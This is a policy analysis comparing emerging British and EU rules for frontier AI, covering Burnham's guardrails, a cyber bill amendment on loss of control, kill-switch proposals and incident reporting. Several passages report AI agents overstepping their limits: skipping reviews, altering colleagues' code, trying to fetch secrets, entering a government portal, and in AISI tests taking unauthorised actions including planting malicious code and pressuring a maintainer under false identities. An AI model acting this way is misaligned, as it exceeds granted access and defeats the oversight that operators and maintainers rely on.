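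De Zoete and Burnikell wrote that they "believe, though remain highly uncertain", that on the current course AI's capabilities could outpace people's ability to oversee and control them. Burnham read this sentence to the committee, but his own phrase, "tipping point", was more confident. AISI's view still deserves weight because the institute tests models before release and has seen evidence that most outside researchers have not.

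### Four guardrails and a Manchester Compact

Burnham announced a new AI Cabinet Committee, which he will chair, to pursue AI's opportunities and manage its risks. He also said the G20 should agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI, built around four guardrails, during Britain's presidency. The leaders' summit is not until November 2027, and he acknowledged that the world could not wait that long to act. 10 Downing Street said AISI would publish details of new international standards before the G20's next meeting, in Miami.

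Recent attacks made AI risk a more urgent subject in Britain. The week before, a cyberattack had forced the Department for Work and Pensions to take services offline, and Burnham said there was evidence that the attackers had used AI tools. Britain recorded more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. The latest Budget had provided £500 million for testing frontier AI, for cyber defences that use AI, and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils.

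Britain has expertise to offer other G20 members. AISI's American counterpart receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of AISI's budget, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*. Burnham offered to open up AISI's capabilities to other countries. That offer is probably his best argument for Britain as a broker, because governments that cannot test frontier models themselves have a practical reason to work with one that can.

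All four guardrails resemble duties that the largest developers already have under the EU code of practice, as the table shows.

| Burnham's guardrail | Closest duties in the EU code | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in | Assess loss of control; do not proceed while the risk is unacceptable | The guardrail sets no point at which a developer must stop |
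| Developers are open with governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly | Give the AI Office a safety framework and model reports; report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days | The guardrail has no deadlines but promises the public more openness |
| Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks | Use independent evaluators, with some exceptions; give outside researchers free access | The guardrail does not define independence or give evaluators a right of access |
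| The public can be confident that AI is a force for good, and bad actors cannot get hold of it | Assess weapons, cyber and manipulation risks; protect models from theft and misuse | The guardrail includes benefits for science and medicine, which the code does not require |

Burnham's guardrail could require more openness than the EU code. The code makes companies publish summaries only in some cases, whereas Burnham wants developers to tell the public about the risks. He has not yet said what they would have to publish, so this is a difference in ambition that may disappear during negotiation.

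The two sides differ most in legal force. Suppose a company discovers after release that people can no longer reliably shut down one of its models. In the EU, the Commission could order the company to withdraw the model. Under the guardrails as Burnham announced them, the company would be breaking an international principle, but no authority could order it to do anything.

Burnham also did not propose fines, which the Commission can impose on model providers. Some in British business want firmer rules too. Stuart Harvey, chief executive of the data company Datactic, said Britain should consider making transparency a condition of operating in the country, because developers were unlikely to be transparent voluntarily.

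Fundamental rights are missing. The EU code at least makes companies consider risks to them and report serious breaches. A frontier model could be easy to switch off and thoroughly tested by outside experts for weapons risks, yet still discriminate against job applicants. Only Burnham's promise that AI will be "a force for good, not harm" could cover that, and it is too vague for a developer to know what to test.

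The Manchester Compact could reach further than EU law in one respect, because the G20 includes the United States, China and India. That reach depends on Trump, who told the UN in September that his government would encourage advanced AI and not "rein it in". He would probably find independent checks on American companies the hardest guardrail to accept.

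## What could British and EU rules for frontier AI look like after 2026?

Burnham's guardrails are not legally binding. In October 2026 the government proposed adding AI to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already before Parliament. This could give British authorities their first legal powers aimed at the developers of frontier models. The European Commission already has such powers, but it is unclear how far it will use them.

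### A cyber bill that grew to cover AI

The bill would update the security rules for essential services such as health, energy and water. According to 10 Downing Street, it would extend the rules to data centres and managed IT providers, make organisations report serious attacks within 24 hours, and raise fines. Ministers introduced it in November 2025, and it reached the House of Lords in June 2026, according to UK Parliament's list of versions.

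At first ministers kept AI out of the bill. In a Commons committee in early 2026, the minister rejected AI-specific incident reporting because it would put "an undue priority on one category or source of risk", according to TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 15*. The minister called the bill "technology-agnostic". The 2023 white paper had similarly argued against singling out technologies.

The government changed its mind after the summer's break-ins. In a written statement on 12 October, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, Narayan (2026) told Parliament that ministers were considering how the bill could protect against "loss of control risks" and how organisations could report near misses (incidents that could have caused harm but did not). A week later the government tabled an amendment.

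Descriptions of that amendment differ. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* presents it as a way to learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent more of them. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) describes much broader powers, under which ministers could inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require them to test their models, and penalise those that refused. If an energy company used a model, its developer could fall under the bill as a critical supplier.

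Both descriptions may be right. Smith is probably describing the most ministers could do with the clause, and Telecompaper what they say they want it for. Telecompaper reports that secondary legislation, the detailed rules ministers make under an Act, will follow consultation with industry. Until those rules exist, nobody can say whether Britain will have a real power to inspect models.

The Lords added a clause on AI agents to the bill, and MPs then debated it. In *Cyber security*, a comment article for LBC, Miller writes that the clause lets the government gather information when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an agent. Chi Onwurah, the chair of the Commons science committee, asked the minister for an example of what the clause would cover, and he said he might have to write to her.

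Miller's main complaint is that reporting near misses stays voluntary. His company, HelmGuard, began monitoring its AI agents and found that they had skipped required reviews and changed colleagues' code. One had tried to fetch secrets from a live system, but the company's defences stopped it. The attempt caused no incident, so the clause would not cover it.

### Amendments the government resisted

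Some peers wanted to go further. Lord Tarassenko sought statutory powers for AISI, and Lord Birt proposed a single Office for Cyber Resilience because the bill covers only 12 sectors, according to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*. The government rejected a single regulator.

The British government also rejected a "kill switch" for AI. The Commons version, UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, would have given ministers "last-resort" powers in an AI emergency. The Lords version would have let ministers order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems that threatened critical infrastructure, national security or human life, according to Mondaq (2026). The Cabinet Office replied that Britain could not "simply turn AI off", because others could still develop or misuse the same systems abroad.

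TechRadar's *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents*, written by an executive at a data company, agrees with the government. Large organisations run thousands of models and agents on shared systems, so shutting everything down to stop one agent could do more damage than the agent. The article argues instead for the continuous testing and monitoring that Article 55 of the AI Act requires.

EU rules provide for monitoring, but they also let the Commission order a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a dangerous model. EU legislators evidently thought this power was worth having, even though it would not stop the model from existing elsewhere. British ministers may be less opposed to a similar power than their reply suggests. Howse (2026), in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill*, reported on 4 September that ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems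 that pose serious national security risks.

### A ban and an inquiry

Alex Sobel's Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill would ban developing, deploying or operating superintelligent AI. The campaign group ControlAI drafted the bill, and Sobel introduced it in September 2026. The bill defines superintelligence as a system that can seriously damage British security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the authorities, according to Mondaq.

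This definition avoids an argument about what intelligence is, but officials would have the practical problem of recognising such a system before it could do any of those things. The bill would therefore let the government monitor and restrict "precursors", the resources and inputs that could help someone build one. Those could well include ordinary chips and research, so much would depend on what officials counted as a precursor.

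According to Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, more than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham to support the bill, but the government said it was not the right approach. Its second reading, the first debate on a bill's principles, was due on 13 November. It is a private member's bill, which means a backbencher rather than a minister introduced it. Such bills rarely become law, and Mondaq thought this one was unlikely to get much further.

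The Commons business committee may have more influence, because it is examining measures that a government could adopt without banning anything. It invited Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to an urgent hearing on 13 October, Nation.Cymru reported. Its questions included:

- whether the law should require companies to submit models for independent safety tests before deployment;
- whether companies would accept mandatory reporting of serious incidents, including deception by AI and evidence of loss of control;
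- which international requirements could prevent a "race to the bottom".

The committee was finishing an inquiry into Britain's economic strategy for AI, and its chair, Liam Byrne, wrote that trust had become the core issue. Ministers have often treated safety rules as a possible obstacle to growth, but the committee, which is responsible for business, was now asking whether growth might depend on them.

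Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would find it hard to tell MPs that mandatory incident reporting is unworkable, because they have signed the EU code, which sets reporting deadlines of 2 to 15 days. Meta, the fourth company, has not signed it.

### What could the EU do next?

The Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic could lead to an inspection of their models, an order to reduce the risks, or a fine. Uuk reports that the open letter to the European Council, where the member states' leaders meet, also calls for the EU to verify developers' claims, for instance about computing power.

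An invented example shows how such a check might work. A company runs 20,000 chips for 60 days, or about 5.2 × 10^6 seconds, and each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second. The total is:

20,000 × 4 × 10^14 × 5.2 × 10^6 ≈ 4.2 × 10^25 operations

That is about four times the threshold at which the AI Act presumes systemic risk. If the company had reported only 9 × 10^24 operations, reliable records of its chips would reveal the discrepancy. Officials would still need to know that the chips were used to train this model rather than to answer customers' questions.

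Britain is interested in the same problem. In his October statement, Narayan said that controlling AI's risks might increasingly depend on independently verifying important claims, and that the government would explore how British hardware expertise could help. A joint verification project would suit both sides, because Britain could contribute engineers and the Commission could give the results legal force.

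The AI Office could also revise the code of practice. Article 56 of the AI Act requires it to encourage and facilitate reviews, particularly as technical standards emerge. The code's reporting deadlines start only when a company learns that its model was involved in an incident. After the summer's incidents, an obvious change would be to set a minimum level of monitoring so that companies find out sooner. A revision could not settle whether the Act covers research on unreleased models, because the code cannot change the Act.

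Officials were already looking beyond the incidents to the automation of AI research. According to Uuk, the AI Office covered it in a review of technological developments that it presented at a meeting of the Act's Advisory Forum on 16 November. AISI's directors wrote to Burnham about it two weeks later.

### Four paths

British and EU proposals suggest four ways rules for frontier AI might develop. These can overlap, and ministers could follow the second while still hoping for the fourth.

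| Path | Event that would make it likelier | Would framings move closer? | Would legal instruments move closer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A British law resembling the EU code | An AI bill in the next King's Speech, which Mondaq does not expect before late 2027 | Slightly, since they already overlap on frontier risks | Yes, a great deal |
| Reporting duties in British cyber law | A National Cyber Action Plan, due on 9 December 2026, that commits ministers to detailed AI rules | Slightly, on loss of control | Yes, on incidents |
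| Continued voluntary testing | A King's Speech in late 2027 without an AI bill | No | No |
| Common standards | The launch of the EU-UK Digital Partnership in early 2027, or agreement at the G20 summit in November 2027 | Yes | Only if both sides put the standards into law |

### A British law like the code

In 2024 Labour promised a law for the most powerful models, but it has not introduced one. The Joint Committee on Human Rights still wants developers to submit such models to AISI, and Tarassenko's amendments would have given the institute statutory powers. If ministers agreed, they could copy much of the EU code and let companies reuse the safety frameworks and model reports they already write for the AI Office, which would keep the extra paperwork small.

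The main obstacle is fear of losing access to models. Smith points out that Britain has no developer of general-purpose models of its own and depends on American and Chinese ones. She cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that, compared with the United States, companies had delayed or withheld 7 percent of model releases in Britain and 11 percent in the EU. She attributes this to regulatory friction.

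These figures support her less than they seem to. Britain had no AI law, so duties like those in the AI Act cannot explain its 7 percent, although data protection law or commercial decisions might. If the whole difference between Britain and the EU came from the AI Act, a similar British law would affect about four more releases in every hundred. The percentages also do not show how important those models were, or whether a delay gave a company time to fix a dangerous fault.

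Such a law would bring Britain and the EU much closer on the legal instrument and the power to inspect models, two of the five points of comparison. It would do little for job applicants or benefit claimants, because the EU protects them mainly through its rules for high-risk systems.

### Reporting duties in cyber law

The government wants this path, and some of the security industry supports it. Carla Baker of the security company Palo Alto Networks praised the focus on incident reporting but warned against "heavy-handed regulation", according to Infosecurity Magazine. Neal Swaelens, the chief executive of Manifold Security, said success would depend on which organisations had to report and how the rules defined an incident. He also wanted companies to monitor their agents as they run. An OpenAI agent had entered the Australian government's Medicare portal, and it took months to detect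 and disclose this.

AISI's tests show why the definition is important. In July it gave advanced agents a cybersecurity challenge and internet access. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* recounts that agents took unauthorised actions in the real world in 10 of 122 runs. One agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and used false identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused, and investigators found no harm from any of the runs.

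AISI had switched off some safeguards to see the most the agents could do, so the 8 percent is not a failure rate for products people can buy. But a reporting law limited to harmful incidents would cover none of the ten runs. The EU code would probably exclude most of them too, since its deadlines apply to breaches, deaths and other serious harm. A British duty to report near misses could therefore be stricter than the EU's rules on this point.

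If Britain put the reporting duty on hospitals and energy companies, its rules would still differ from the EU code, which puts that duty on developers. Adding loss of control to a law on essential services would bring British law closer to the EU code's list of risks, but the two framings would move only a little, because the British law's purpose would still be national resilience.

### Continued voluntary testing

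If ministers do nothing more, AISI will go on testing the models that companies choose to show it. Developers have reason to like this arrangement because they can stop cooperating if the terms become inconvenient. The American government also prefers voluntary methods. In June 2026 Trump signed an order creating a voluntary process for developers to share models with his government before release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*.

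AISI's access has already proved fragile. After Washington blocked foreign testers, British officials had to win it back through talks at the United Nations and at a gathering of AI developers that the King hosted in Scotland, as Narayan told Parliament. Anthropic also decided not to submit Claude Mythos 5.1 to AISI before release. Mondaq reports fears that this was part of a strategy to keep new models under American control.

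Voluntary cooperation can work when a regulator also has formal powers. Meta agreed to let the British data protection authority monitor its AI agent Muse as the product develops, according to Legal 500's *Meta’s Muse And The Regulation Of AI Agents In The UK* (2026). If Meta stopped cooperating, the authority could open a formal investigation, which AISI could not do.

This path would not change how Britain and the EU frame AI risk. Their conduct would differ more if the Commission began to inspect and fine companies, because Britain would have no comparable enforcement.

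### Does the EU code protect Britain anyway?

Ministers who want to avoid a law could reply that Britain gets much of the code's benefit without one. Companies usually train one model and release it in many countries, so if a developer removes dangerous biology from the training data or protects a model's weights from theft, people in Britain benefit as much as people in the EU. Political scientists call the spread of EU rules through global companies the "Brussels effect".

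The argument has some support. Within a month of the code's publication, at least one developer had organised its safety framework around the four risks the code requires its signatories to assess. But the leading companies had already promised such frameworks at the Seoul summit, so it is hard to tell how much of their testing is due to the EU.

Other benefits of the code stop at the EU's borders:

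- Companies send their model reports and incident reports to the AI Office and have no duty to copy them to AISI.
- The Commission can order a company to withdraw a model from the EU market, but the company could continue to offer it in Britain.
- A developer could keep a risky model out of the EU to avoid the rules and still release it in London.

The last possibility is not far-fetched, given that companies delayed or withheld a larger share of models in the EU than in Britain.

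The more basic objection is that British authorities have no powers of their own under this arrangement. They depend on a regulator in Brussels that answers to other governments and may have other priorities. Anthropic's decision on Mythos 5.1 is an example. The company has signed the EU code, but its signature gave AISI no right to test the model.

At least one British regulator already has powers over AI developers. The data protection authority has supervised the largest model developers, and ten of them have changed their practices or promised to, according to Burges Salmon's *Ten AI Giants, One Regulator And A Lesson For Everyone Else* (2026). The ten include Meta and DeepSeek, neither of which has signed the EU code. The authority also opened a formal investigation into Grok.

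These changes concern personal data and include clearer information and stronger ways for people to exercise their rights. British data protection law gives no one the power to check whether a model could help make a pathogen. British regulators therefore have more legal power over privacy in frontier models than over the catastrophic risks that ministers talk about most.

### Common standards, and Washington's influence

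Burnham hopes to agree international AI rules through the G20, as a Manchester Compact, and MPs from other parties also want international rules. Ben Lake of Plaid Cymru, who led a Commons debate on 19 November, wants common standards to keep advanced AI under human control, according to Nation.Cymru's *Plaid Cymru MP urges Burnham to push for global AI safeguards*. The Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, favours both a treaty to pause work on superintelligence and an agency modelled on the one that inspects nuclear sites, Nation.Cymru reported.

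Canada has proposed an international Technology Stability Board for AI, and the open letter to the European Council asks the EU to support it, according to Uuk. The name recalls the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 set up in 2009 to watch for threats to the world's financial system. Mark Carney, who became Canada's prime minister in 2025, chaired that board for seven years. The Financial Stability Board cannot bind its members, who put its standards into effect through their own laws.

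If Canada has the same model in mind, its proposal could suit both Britain and the EU, because each could adopt a shared standard while keeping its own legal system. Both insisted on protecting their legal systems when they announced their Digital Partnership. But a board that relies on national laws would do little to narrow the legal gap if Britain had no law for applying the board's standards.

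The US government is the largest obstacle for both Britain and the EU, because Trump opposes international control of AI. He can put pressure on Britain by restricting AISI's access to models, and on the EU through the American companies that the AI Act covers.

But American policy could change. In September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed to ban superintelligence, pause advanced AI development until rules are in place, and imprison offenders for up to 20 years, according to Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up*. The Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027. Trump could still veto such a bill, and many Democrats may not support one that goes so far.

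Technical cooperation looks easier than a treaty. On 16 October three American security and standards agencies published voluntary practices on "control incidents". Eurasia Review defines these as significant actions by highly capable agents that breach the limits set by their task or by human oversight, without an instruction from an operator or an attacker. It argues for near-miss reports that organisations and countries can compare. If AISI and the AI Office adopted the American definition, or one close to it, Britain, the EU and the United States could at least count the same events.

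Sharing the reports would be simpler between Britain and the EU than across the G20. The British cyber bill would allow officials to share information only with partners in the European Economic Area (the EU, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein), Switzerland and the Five Eyes alliance, according to Telecompaper. They could exchange information with France, Canada and the United States but not with China or India, which Burnham also needs for his compact.
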